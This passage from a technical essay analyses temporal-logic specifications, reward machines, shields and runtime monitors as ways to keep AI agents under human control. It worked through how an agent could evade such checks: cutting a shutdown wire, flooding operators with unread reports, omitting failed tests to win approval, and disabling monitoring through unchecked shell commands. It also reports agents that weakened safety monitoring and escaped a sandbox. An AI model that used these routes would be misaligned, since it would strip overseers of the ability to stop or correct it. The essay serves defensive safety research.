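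"PAC-learnable" is also a weaker claim here than in the 2021 paper, because it requires a bound on the number of samples, but not necessarily a polynomial one. In the proof, the learner treats every possible history of up to H steps as a separate state, and the number of histories grows exponentially with H. So the result shows that learning is possible in principle, but a designer would need a better algorithm to make it practical.

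### Learning in the limit

The weakest guarantee is that the learned policies eventually approach the best one, with no bound on how long that takes. Alur and colleagues asked in 2021 whether any algorithm achieves even this for all LTL formulas. The algorithm described earlier does, by solving a series of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1. In the example with two routines, it will learn which one seals the wire once the effects have appeared often enough, but its output won't show when that has happened.

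### Starting again after a mistake

Nearly all of these results assume the learner can restart. Either it can return to the initial state at any time, or the algorithm sends it back after a fixed number of steps. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, every run restarted after ten steps. In the button example, a restart puts the agent back in the Working state with the wire intact, even if it had just cut the wire for good.

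Restarts are harmless in a simulator, though the simulator's transition probabilities may still be wrong. In the real world, a restart requires somebody to take the agent out of Disconnected and repair the wire. If people can always do that, they have not really lost control, but otherwise the learner gets only one attempt.

The method by Kazemi and colleagues, which needs no restarts, covers only what they call absolute liveness properties. A formula has this property if some trajectory satisfies it and any trajectory that satisfies it still does after any finite beginning is added. F G c meets this definition, but G c does not, because adding one disconnected step to the start of a trajectory on which humans are always in control violates it.

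The restriction exists because a learner with only one run will make mistakes early on, and those mistakes must not prevent it from ever satisfying the formula. The automaton resets described earlier serve the same purpose. They let an agent under F G c take back a premature declaration of "from now on, always connected", but under G c a reset would erase the record of an actual violation.

Kazemi and colleagues note that putting F in front of any satisfiable formula makes it an absolute liveness property. Doing this to G c gives F G c, which changes "humans remain in control" to "humans eventually have control for good". Byrnes warns against exactly this change of meaning in drawing his distinction.

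The button example also fails their condition on the environment, because Off is final. They relax the condition for some formulas, including G F c and F G c, but only if the agent inevitably leaves every state outside one connected group. The button example fails this relaxed condition too, since the agent can stay in Disconnected forever. If operators restarted the agent after every shutdown, the example would qualify, but the learner would depend on people again.

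### What happens to control during training

A PAC guarantee covers only the policy at the end of training. If ε and δ are both 0.05 and the best policy always maintains human control, the trained agent might still fail to maintain it in almost 10% of cases overall. The guarantee doesn't limit how early or how badly the agent fails in those cases.

This guarantee does not cover the training itself, and some of the methods require violations during training. The convergence proof that Kazemi and colleagues rely on assumes that the learner updates its estimate for every action in every state infinitely often, which for the button includes cutting the wire. A learner that meets this condition under F G c therefore violates the formula over its endless training run, even as its estimates converge to those of a policy that satisfies it. The algorithm by Perez and colleagues initially treats cutting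 the wire as a certain success, so nothing favors leaving the wire alone until the algorithm has tried both actions often enough. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the Q-learning agents were still choosing a random action at one step in ten when training ended. If each random choice in Working were equally likely to be either of two actions, such an agent would cut the wire at about one working step in twenty, however well it had learned not to.

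Better exploration cannot fully solve this. If the agent in the example of the two routines has to learn in the real environment without restarts, its learning algorithm, including its exploration, is another policy that depends on history. The chances of success in the two environments still add up to 1, so in at least one of them the agent loses control with probability at least one half. This holds whether or not the agent knows p, and however much time it has.

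The same is nearly true for a formula that the theorem counts as learnable. Suppose p is 0.01 and the requirement is control for the first 1,000 steps. An agent that can restart will quickly learn the right routine, but if it has only one attempt, one routine will almost certainly take effect within the 1,000 steps, and in one of the two environments this destroys the wire at least about half the time.

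The agent can do better only if it gets information from somewhere other than its own trials. People could tell it which routine is dangerous, or it could practise in an accurate simulator. A shield could block the dangerous routine during training, but whoever builds the shield must already know which routine that is.

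## Wrong formulas and wrong labels

A learner's guarantees all depend on a formula and labels that people supply. If the formula is wrong, or if c is true when nobody is in control, better training only makes the agent meet the wrong requirement more reliably. Several experiments have measured how often people and language models get formulas wrong. There is less evidence about labels, although for human control they are probably harder to get right than the formula.

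### Mistakes in writing and reading formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports a four-round survey of students and researchers on LTL. The survey was prompted by a talk in which a roboticist introduced LTL with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience spotted. The first round collected typical mistakes from 90 students. In the later rounds, participants translated short formulas into English, and English sentences about very simple systems, such as a panel with three coloured lights, into formulas.

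| Participants | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used or met LTL before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who reasoned aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing matters more here, because a tool will enforce whatever formula the author wrote.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. Suppose an operator wants the agent to be off one step after any press and writes p → X o. Without a G in front, the formula covers only the first step. The agent starts in Working, where nobody has pressed the button yet, so every policy satisfies the formula vacuously. The corrected rule, G(p → X o), may still need a second G. It requires the agent to be off for only one step after a press, so an agent that can restart itself may do so immediately afterwards. The operator probably meant G(p → X G o), which requires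 the agent to stay off from then on. Some participants assumed that a light stays as it is unless the formula says otherwise, which would make the second G seem unnecessary.

Another typical mistake appeared in a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Asked to write "red is on exactly once", 14 people, some of them specialists, wrote a formula that says red is on at some step and never again after that. It leaves out the steps before. For the button, the matching requirement might be that the wire is out of action for exactly one step, while somebody services it. The same mistake gives

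F(¬c ∧ X G c).

An agent can cut the wire at each of the first million presses and still satisfy this formula, as long as the wire eventually stays connected. The correct formula is c U (¬c ∧ X G c), which also requires the wire to be intact before the service.

The follow-up collected over 3,000 responses in five surveys. The share of wrong answers in the writing task ranged from 21% in a course on self-programming agents to 66% among students who had only read about LTL in a textbook. It was 34% at a symposium of specialists, though they were short of time. The surveys also did not all use the same questions.

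People also misread formulas. In the 2022 study, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who reasoned aloud read "until" in its weak sense, which allows the second event never to happen. Someone who makes this mistake could approve c U r, "control until humans release it", without noticing that it gives the agent a reason to obtain a release.

### Judging whether a formula is good enough

A person can understand every symbol in a formula and still overlook what it permits. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* with 62 adults and a game of capture the flag on a grid. In each of 30 cases, participants saw a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic for the blue team's movements. They decided whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. If not, they said whether the specification ruled out all plans or allowed some that lose.

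They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. They did well on valid specifications, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop there. That habit is particularly bad for checking requirements about human control, because an obedient agent satisfies most of the flawed formulas too. F c and G F c look reasonable until someone searches for a policy that satisfies them but keeps people from stopping the agent.

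Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who had it were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants preferred English text to symbols, but it made no significant difference to their accuracy. The game was new to everyone, so operators who know their system well might do better. Still, Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that claimed people could interpret such specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

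### Language models as translators

Language models can now write the formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, had each model translate each one five times, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. They concluded that general-purpose models already do this well enough to be useful in practice, without special training.

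*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. A program generated the formulas at random and checked whether each answer was logically equivalent to the original. Claude Opus 4.7 got 68% right without worked examples and 69% with them, and GPT-5.5 got 63% and 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became longer and more deeply nested. The largest had 80 symbols, far more than "always in control" needs, so these figures probably understate how well current models would translate a typical control requirement.

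Some of the difficulty came from the English sentences, which other language models had paraphrased. Human reviewers rewrote 29% of the paraphrases after checking those that no tested model could translate. The rewrites raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points. A sentence like "humans should keep control until they hand it over" also leaves open whether a handover has to happen, so a translator has to guess.

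As a safeguard, Bayat and colleagues' system translates each formula back into English by fixed rules and builds a controller only after the user confirms the translation. This should catch many mistranslations, but it may be less effective against loopholes, since the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment did no better with English text than with symbols.

The requirement closest to "humans remain in control" was that people can force a shutdown within two steps. Expressing it requires alternating-time logic, where automatic checking is harder. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) explains that two correct translations may use different names for the parties and events, and that there is no shared model in which to compare them. Its accuracy figures therefore combine exact matches with answers that another language model judged correct.

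### Learning a formula from examples

People who can't write a formula may still recognise good and bad behaviour. A learning algorithm can search for a formula that is true of the good demonstrations and false of the bad ones. It usually looks for the shortest such formula, because a long enough one could fit any finite set of consistent examples without capturing what they have in common.

Take one good and one bad run of the button example:

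- Good: Working, Working, Pressed, Off.
- Bad: Working, Disconnected, Disconnected, Disconnected.

No single label separates the runs at the first step, but four formulas with two symbols do:

| Formula | Meaning | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| G c | The wire is always intact | Work until a press, then comply |
| X c | The wire is intact at the second step | Cut it at the third |
| F p | Somebody presses the button | Wait for a press, then cut the wire |
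| F o | The agent eventually turns off | Evade a million presses, then comply |

The demonstrations give no reason to prefer one of these formulas to another. More examples help if they are the right ones, so *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) lets the learner choose them. The learner keeps a list of all formulas up to some size that fit the answers so far. It then picks two, constructs a run that satisfies only one of them, and asks a teacher whether the run is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula.

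In the button example, two questions are enough to choose among the four formulas. The learner's first question is about a run in which the agent works for three steps with the wire intact and nobody presses the button. If the teacher accepts this run, that rules out F p and F o. The second question is about a run in which the agent cuts the wire after the second step. If the teacher rejects this run, only G c is left.

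In Roy and Huang's example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up the next. The learner found the right formula after the teacher judged 16 runs and gave one hint in plain English. Without the hint, it needed 20 runs. When the learner compared every remaining candidate formula, it identified all 36 target formulas in their tests. This took about six questions on average after an initial ten runs. But the teacher was a program that knew the target and never misjudged a run.

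Their guarantee of finding the target holds only if the target is among the formulas searched. If the vocabulary has no label for whether people can reach the button, the learner cannot find a formula that rules out blocking access, even with unlimited questions.

On a finite run, G F c and F G c both mean that the wire is intact at the last step, so a teacher who judges only finite runs can't show which one the learner should adopt for an agent that runs forever. Runs of fewer than a thousand steps also can't distinguish "always connected" from "connected for the first thousand steps". The learner chooses "always connected" because it is shorter, and that happens to be the safer choice here.

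If the learner stops early, Roy and Huang can still bound how often its formula misclassifies runs drawn from a fixed distribution. This bound gives little protection once an agent optimises the formula. If the formula misclassifies 1% of the runs in that distribution, and some of that 1% are the most productive runs, a capable agent has a reason to produce them every time.

Demonstrations can also contain recording errors. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows the learner to change up to k labels in each recorded run. Suppose a sensor drops out for one step in a good run, so the record reads connected, disconnected, connected. A learner that cannot change labels must reject G c, but with k = 1 it can keep G c by treating the middle reading as an error. It would do the same if the agent had really cut the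 wire for one step and the demonstrators had approved. The designer sets k and so has to know how unreliable the records are.

### What the detector sees

So far, the learner or translator has only had to arrange symbols correctly. Somebody must also match each symbol to a condition in the world. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) scored these two tasks separately and found that existing systems translated the logical structure very well but were notably worse at matching the symbols to conditions.

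Most research on reward machines assumes that a correct labelling function already exists. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, avoid this assumption by training a neural network to produce the labels together with the reward machine that uses them. Their agents generally did better than agents with an ordinary neural memory on simulated navigation tasks. However, the network learns from rewards, so the environment must already reward the right behaviour. For human control, somebody would have to recognise control well enough to reward it.

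A designer might instead build a detector by hand. Suppose the agent sends its operators a report at each step in Working, and they either answer "continue" or press the button. The detector sets c to true whenever the wire is intact and an operator has responded. This seems better than checking only the wire, because it requires a person to be involved.

Suppose the agent can now choose between short reports and very long ones. Operators read the short ones and find a reason to press the button at 1% of steps. They soon stop reading the long ones and approve whatever the agent shows them.

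| | Short reports | Long reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a press per step | 1% | 0 |
| Detector's value for c | always true | always true |
| Would operators stop a faulty agent? | yes | no |
| Discounted output | 9.17 | 10 |

Both policies satisfy G c with probability 1 and obey the shutdown rule. Even an agent that gives control strict priority over output will therefore send long reports, because the two policies are equal on control and long reports lead to more output.

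The detector could require operators to keep each report open for a minute, but they can do that without reading it. A better test would plant reports with known faults and measure how many the operators catch, which is closer to measuring what they are able to do. It still covers only the planted reports, so an agent that can recognise those has a reason to make them short and clear and the rest long.

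### Labels that are wrong at random

Random errors are easier to handle, though they can cause serious problems for G c. Suppose the wire never breaks, but its sensor gives a wrong reading at 1% of steps. The reward machine for G c moves permanently to *violated* at the first false alarm. From then on, the agent has no incentive to leave the wire intact, even though nobody has lost control. The chance that the machine is still in *clean* is 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000.

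*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses its knowledge of the sensor to calculate how probable each event is, instead of trusting single readings. From these probabilities, it keeps a probability for every state the reward machine might be in.

Suppose the wire was intact a moment ago, breaks permanently with probability 0.001 per step, and has the same sensor as before. By Bayes' rule, one "disconnected" reading raises the probability of a break to only about 9%, because false alarms are much more common than breaks. A second consecutive reading raises it to about 91%. The agent can therefore ignore an isolated false alarm and still respond quickly to a real break.

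The method also learns the machine, giving more weight to histories with less uncertainty. When the agent's experience no longer seems to fit the current machine, the method learns a new one. In tests with several kinds of sensor noise, Parac and colleagues found that their agents did about as well as agents with handmade machines, and better than agents that relied on a neural memory. In their setting, though, the agent receives a signal from the environment when it has reached its goal or a dead end, and there is no comparable signal when people have lost control.

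Noisy rewards cause a related problem. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, point out that older methods either find no reward machine that fits noisy rewards or learn a huge one that fits the noise. Their method needs a known limit on the noise and assumes that the noise doesn't hide the difference between rewards with different averages. They also mention an earlier proof that learning is impossible when rewards may be corrupted arbitrarily.

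### Why optimisation is worse than noise

Suppose a detector gives the wrong answer with probability q at every step, whatever the agent does. If people are truly in control for a share s of all steps, the detector will report control for a share of

q + (1 − 2q)s.

As long as q is below one half, this number rises with s, so an agent that maximises reported control also maximises real control. With q = 0.01, a policy that keeps people in control 95% of the time scores 0.941, and one that does so half the time scores 0.5. Noise slows learning but does not change the ranking of these policies.

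The formula no longer holds when the agent's choices affect the errors. Suppose the detector is right whenever the agent sends a short report and wrong whenever it sends a long one. During testing, 99% of the reports were short, so the detector was right at 99% of steps and an engineer might reasonably call it accurate. After training, the agent sends only long reports, so the same detector is wrong at every step.

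More data from the old behaviour won't reveal this problem. Averaging several detectors helps only if they fail in different situations. For example, two detectors that count approvals will both report control when operators approve everything.

### The logbook and the recogniser

One commenter under Byrnes's 2021 post made two points that bear on this problem. The first was that if a logbook recorded every event as it happened, a preference about the logbook's contents in the far future could replace a preference about the whole course of events. The commenter acknowledged that this depends on accurate records, but thought the world contains so many records that nobody could secretly alter them all consistently.

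Byrnes replied with two extreme cases. If the agent can hack the logbook, it will, and it then behaves like any other agent that pursues a future state. If nobody can tamper with the logbook, the agent in effect cares about the history, and the logbook is just part of how the designers built the agent.

A reward machine for G c stores a single record, either *clean* or *violated*. Here an agent only has to falsify the records the detector reads, even if the commenter is right that it couldn't falsify every record in the world. The long reports don't require even one false entry, because operators did answer "continue" and the log records that accurately.

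The same commenter later objected to the idea of a recogniser for corrigible plans. If an agent looks for plans that work, and a plan works only if it passes the recogniser, then fooling the recogniser becomes part of the task. A rule simple enough to build into the available actions would avoid this problem, just as the rules built into a chess program prevent illegal moves. But the commenter doubted that corrigibility is that simple, and thought the constraint might have to become more sophisticated as the agent's plans do.

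Byrnes answered with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. Her concept of saving it is in her head, and she uses it to judge plans as she understands them. If somebody offered her a device that would make her falsely believe the rainforest was safe, she would refuse, because she understands that using the device wouldn't save the rainforest.

This answers one form of the objection well. An agent rewarded for a detector's output gains by deceiving the detector. But an agent that judges its plans beforehand, using a concept of control it understands, can recognize that people would lose control under a plan to deceive the detector. A designer can't produce the second kind of agent just by rewarding it for a label.

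The reply leaves open whether the concept itself is right. Byrnes imagined asking Sally and her colleague Ahmed, who also wants to save the rainforest, about strange cases. Would moving every tree and animal to another planet count as saving it? Would it count to destroy the forest and simulate it atom by atom? They would probably disagree on some of these cases, and each would then think the other was exploiting a flaw in the concept. Byrnes called this a real problem and suggested that the agent should notice when a plan applies its concepts to unfamiliar situations. It could then rate the plan lower or ask a human.

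Such flaws matter more when the agent searches through more plans. Suppose its concept wrongly classifies one plan in a million as leaving humans in control. An agent that considers ten plans will almost never encounter a misclassified one, while an agent that considers ten million will find about ten. If plans that take away control are also more productive, as they are in the button example, the agent is likely to choose one of those ten. Asking a human to approve the plan helps only if that person understands it and doesn't approve everything they see.

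### When an instruction counts as permission

Authorisation labels can be wrong even without deception. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

Such a misunderstanding can arise in applying the formula c W r, "control until humans release it, if they ever do". Let c mean that the monitoring is intact and r that the operators have agreed to give it up. Suppose an operator tells the agent to stop whatever is slowing down a job, and the monitoring program is one of the things slowing it down. Switching off the monitoring is allowed if the instruction makes r true, and violates the formula if it doesn't. The formula doesn't settle whether the operator meant to give up the monitoring.

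Because c W r stops requiring c at the first release, the risk from rare misreadings grows over time. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 routine instructions a day and the labelling function mistakes one in 10,000 for a release. The chance of at least one false release within 30 days is 95%, and after a false release the formula no longer protects the monitoring. The designer could reduce the damage by making each release cover one named action for a limited time. Requiring explicit consent would prevent many misreadings, but the agent would then have to stop and ask whenever an ordinary instruction might affect the monitoring.

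## Enforcing temporal rules on language-model agents

Operators can check a rule while the agent runs and block any action that would break it, rather than relying on training. The agent's motives then matter less, because even an agent that wants to break the rule can't do so if a separate program rejects the command. This approach suits language models because they act by requesting actions, such as database queries or shell commands, from other software, which can check each request before carrying it out.

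### Shielding

Reinforcement learning has an older form of this approach. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh and colleagues, describes a program called a shield that operates between the learner and its environment. The designer supplies a safety formula and a rough model of the environment, and an algorithm builds the shield from them.

Take G c, "humans are always in control", and suppose the agent in Working can also install an update. The installation takes one step and then disconnects the button, whatever the agent does. The shield works as follows:

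1. The algorithm turns the formula into an automaton and combines it with the environment model, as for a reward machine.
2. It marks every combined state that already violates the formula. Here that includes Disconnected.
3. It also marks every state where each available action might lead to a marked state. This adds the state in which the agent is installing the update.
4. It repeats the third step until it finds no new states. Working stays unmarked because the agent can keep working, and Pressed stays unmarked because it can comply.
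5. While the agent runs, the shield allows an action only if every state it might lead to is unmarked.

The shield therefore blocks the update as well as the wire cutter. A filter that checked only one step ahead would allow the update, and blocking actions after that would not help.

A shield doesn't depend on how the agent learns, because it needs only the formula, the environment model and the agent's observable behaviour. It can also protect people during training, which a guarantee about the final policy doesn't cover. In most of the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielding also improved learning. The main drawback of shielding is that somebody must already know roughly which actions are unsafe and when. Alshiekh and colleagues consider this unavoidable when the same action can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another.

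The fifth step also treats random events as if an opponent chose them, however unlikely they are. If the model includes a one-in-a-billion chance that the wire breaks during any working step, the algorithm marks Working too, and the agent can do nothing there. A designer who wants a useful agent has to leave such accidents out of the model. The guarantee then covers what the agent does to the wire, but not wear.

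### What a monitor can establish from one run

A monitor sees only a finite history, which limits what it can enforce:

| Requirement | Can a finite history show a violation? | Can it show success? |
|---|---|---|
| Always connected (G c) | yes | no |
| Connected for the first 1,000 steps | yes | yes |
| Eventually off (F o) | no | yes |
| Connected again and again, forever (G F c) | no | no |
| A press would stop the agent | only if somebody presses | only for that press |

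The first two are safety properties, so a monitor can refuse the action that would complete a violation. Under G F c, there is never a reason to refuse an action, because an agent that cuts the wire might still repair it later. The monitor also can't check the last requirement unless somebody presses the button, since an agent that blocks access to the button can leave the same history as an obedient one. Operators can learn more from a drill in which they stop the agent, but a drill shows only that the button worked that time.

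A monitor can't enforce even a safety property if the violation doesn't come from an action the monitor controls. Refusing commands can't keep a wire from corroding, and it can't make an agent shut down after someone presses the shutdown button if the agent can wait instead. Enforcing a shutdown rule requires a way to end the agent's activity as well as a filter on its requests.

### Rules on the order of tool calls

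Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, apply runtime checking to language models. Their system, Agent-C, keeps a history of every tool call, with its inputs, its output and relevant facts about the tools' data. A typical rule for a shop's customer-service agent is that it must identify a customer before it looks up an order. In simplified form:

`Before(get_order(order = x), True, find_user(email = any), output = owner of x)`

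This means that if the agent looks up order x at time t, it must have called the identification tool at an earlier time t′, and the tool must have returned the owner of x. "True" means that the rule applies to every order. Other rules can require a later call ("After"), restrict every call to a tool ("Forall"), or require some call or sequence of calls ("Exists" and "Seq").

Rules can also depend on the shop's records. For example, one rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions but still tried to refund a credit-card purchase to PayPal when the customer insisted. Under Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a human.

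Agent-C checks each call before it runs:

1. The model writes a proposed tool call.
2. Agent-C looks up the facts that the rules mention.
3. It adds the call to the history and asks a solver, a program for testing logical formulas, whether any complete run could start this way and satisfy every rule.
4. If the solver finds that one could, the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again.
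5. After a set number of failed attempts, the model gets an error message that lists possible reasons.

When Agent-C can see the model's next-token probabilities, it can do this during generation and discard only part of the text. With commercial models, it has to prompt again from the start. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, working during generation raised the share of retail tasks completed within the rules from 37% to 42%.

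Kamath and colleagues prove that if the history so far complies with the rules and Agent-C allows a call, the history still complies with that call added. They also prove that every run Agent-C marks as safely ended satisfies all the rules.

"Complies" has a particular meaning here, which matters for rules about repair. The solver asks only whether *some* continuation would satisfy the rules. Suppose we write "after cutting the wire, mend it":

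`After(cut_wire, True, mend_wire, True)`

The agent can cut the wire and make a thousand other calls, and each call passes because the agent could still mend the wire later. If the agent tries to finish with the wire cut, Agent-C marks the run as ended in error, but the wire stays cut. The second proof doesn't cover that run. An "After" rule also can't refer to the output of the later call, so it requires the agent to call the mending tool but doesn't require the repair to work.

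### How well the checks worked

The tests used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial tasks to each, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, which checks hand-written rules, and DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as a judge. These are the retail results, in percent:

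| Model | Guard | Ordinary tasks: kept the rules | Ordinary tasks: kept the rules and finished | Adversarial tasks: did the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7 | 25.5 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0 | 76.5 | 29.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 0 |
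| GPT-5 | none | 91.9 | 71.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 0 |

Agent-C enforces the same policy that defines keeping the rules, so its scores of 100 suggest that the program works as intended, not that the policy is a good one. The fourth column is more informative. Blocking forbidden calls didn't reduce the number of tasks completed, and with Qwen3-32B the agent completed about twice as many within the rules as it did without a guard. The airline results were less one-sided, and there Qwen3-32B did slightly better with AgentSpec (39%) than with Agent-C (36%). Checking also increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B to 480 seconds, compared with 333 without a guard.

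Agent-C's results look unusually good next to the wider literature. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) covers 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety rules for language-model agents. It describes runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules. In one study of household agents, monitoring cut unsafe actions by 65%. But its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches, and no approach in the review offers sound and complete checking that scales, uses accurate specifications and leaves the agent as useful as before.

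The survey's most striking finding comes from another study on τ-bench, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely because they found other unsafe routes. The survey calls this the verifier tax. Agent-C had the opposite effect on the same benchmark, possibly because its rules covered every route scored as unsafe, so the agent had to find a permitted one. If so, the result depends on having a complete policy, which is easier to write for refunds than for human oversight. Dantas and colleagues stress that the evidence for the verifier tax comes from a single study, and they give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty.

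They regard specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 25% to 34% of English descriptions into a standard planning language. Kamath and colleagues got better results with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote rules for the shop that worked as well as handmade ones in their test. But the shop's policy already named definite actions and records, unlike "keep humans in control."

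### Branching and probabilistic rules

Temporal logic dominates this literature. Under the survey's definition, a safety property can be a formula in LTL, CTL or PCTL (a version of CTL with probabilities), and the formula is evaluated on the single sequence of actions that the agent produces. CTL is useful for oversight because it can express that the agent can still reach Off. But a single sequence has only one continuation, so the same formula would mean only that the agent does reach Off.

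To check the original claim, a tool needs a model of what else could happen. For a probabilistic rule, such as "a press leads to Off within two steps with probability at least 0.99", the model must also include probabilities. Operators could estimate the probability in this example from drills, but they would need about 300 in a row without a failure to support the 0.99 bound with 95% confidence. The estimate would apply only if the agent behaved the same way outside drills.

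### Two rules for oversight

Agent-C's language can express simple oversight rules. One forbids the agent to switch off its monitoring:

`Forall(set_monitoring(state = s), s != "off")`

Agent-C will refuse every call that breaks this rule. But the rule covers only one tool, and an agent that can also run shell commands could stop the monitoring program or fill the disk where that program writes its records. The history would show a shell command, which the rule doesn't cover. The designer can add rules about shell commands, but an allowed command might start a script that disables the monitoring an hour later without another tool call. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data while the agent runs, so such a script falls outside their guarantee.

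A capable agent may well look for such routes. OpenAI described a model that spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, so that it could upload its work to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI concluded that checking individual actions was no longer enough to track what a long-running model was trying to do. A temporal rule covers whole sequences of actions, but only patterns that its writers anticipated.

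The other rule is "no deployment before approval":

`Before(deploy(version = v), True, approve(version = w), w = v and output = "granted")`

Because the versions must match, the agent can't use an old approval for new software. But the rule doesn't restrict how the agent gets the approval. Suppose a new version fails a security test, the agent leaves this out of its summary, and the reviewer approves the version. The history satisfies the rule because the approval comes before the deployment and is for the right version.

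In the τ-bench experiments, a tool called `action_confirmed` records that a customer has agreed to an action. If the agent calls this tool as it calls the others, it might be able to record an agreement without having to mislead anyone into giving one. The history would show only that the agent reported an agreement, which is weaker evidence than a record made by the customer. A deployment system should instead take the reviewer's decision through a channel the agent can't write to.

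The rule could also require the test database to list version v as passed, so that the agent would gain nothing by omitting a failed test from its summary. The agent could still hide a fault that no test covers, and reviewers are there partly to find such faults.

### Stopping output within 35 seconds

A time limit on halting is easier to enforce than honest approval. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. We can write this as

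G(h → G₍≥35₎ ¬y),

where h means that Control Room, as OpenAI calls the system, receives an order to halt the job, and y means that the job receives model output. The subscript means "from 35 seconds later onward". (The formula ignores jobs that operators later allow to resume.) As in the shutdown rule, the inner G is needed so that a job can't pause briefly and then carry on.

This is a safety property, because a single output after the limit is enough to violate it. The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Control Room enforces it. Control Room receives the job's identifier and marks the job as terminated. The next time the job requests output from the model, the servers check its permission and refuse, so stopping the job doesn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction. According to the Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*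 (日本時事新聞, 2026), the delay arises because the servers cache recent permissions, and OpenAI is working to reduce it to zero.

For the jobs it covers, this lets people end the model's output whatever the agent does, provided the agent can't tamper with the servers or obtain a new permission. Controlling the effects of the agent's actions requires more, partly because timing starts only when Control Room receives the order.

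An incident that predates OpenAI's announcement of Control Room shows how much can happen before anyone sends a halt order. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training got through a gap in its sandbox and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the staff member had sent a halt order on acknowledging the alert, a 35-second limit would have ended the output within about 16 minutes of that first question. If staff had needed the two and a half hours to decide, the limit would have made almost no difference.

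日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem. If each agent in such a group made one tool call every five seconds, the group could make 70,000 calls in the 35 seconds between the halt order and the limit. Stopping the output also doesn't undo earlier calls or end a program that an agent has already started on another machine. In the September incident, the outside chatbot would have kept running too, since OpenAI's servers don't supply its output.

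The formula is also vacuously true if nobody ever gives a halt order. If an agent hides its faults from the monitors, or persuades staff that an alert is false, nobody gives the order and the 35-second limit never applies.

OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system also stops model output if Control Room itself goes down, which the stop button in our example does not do. The button would have this feature if cutting its wire sent the agent to Off. The agent would then no longer have a reason to cut the wire, because doing so would end its own output. As before, it could still gain by hiding its faults or by keeping people away from the button.

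## Which requirements of corrigibility a temporal objective meets

Stopping on request, which OpenAI's halt system enforces, is only one part of corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, listed four minimum requirements:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
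3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

The same paper gives a second, more technical list for an agent with a shutdown button. This list adds that the agent must not press the button or get anyone else to press it, and that it should pursue its normal goal until someone presses the button.

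### Accepting correction

The strongest candidate for shutdown combines two requirements from earlier sections. The first is the rule G(p → X G o), meaning "after a press, the agent turns off and stays off", and the second is that people can force a shutdown within two steps from every state the policy reaches. Together they rule out ignoring the button, cutting its wire and blocking access to it.

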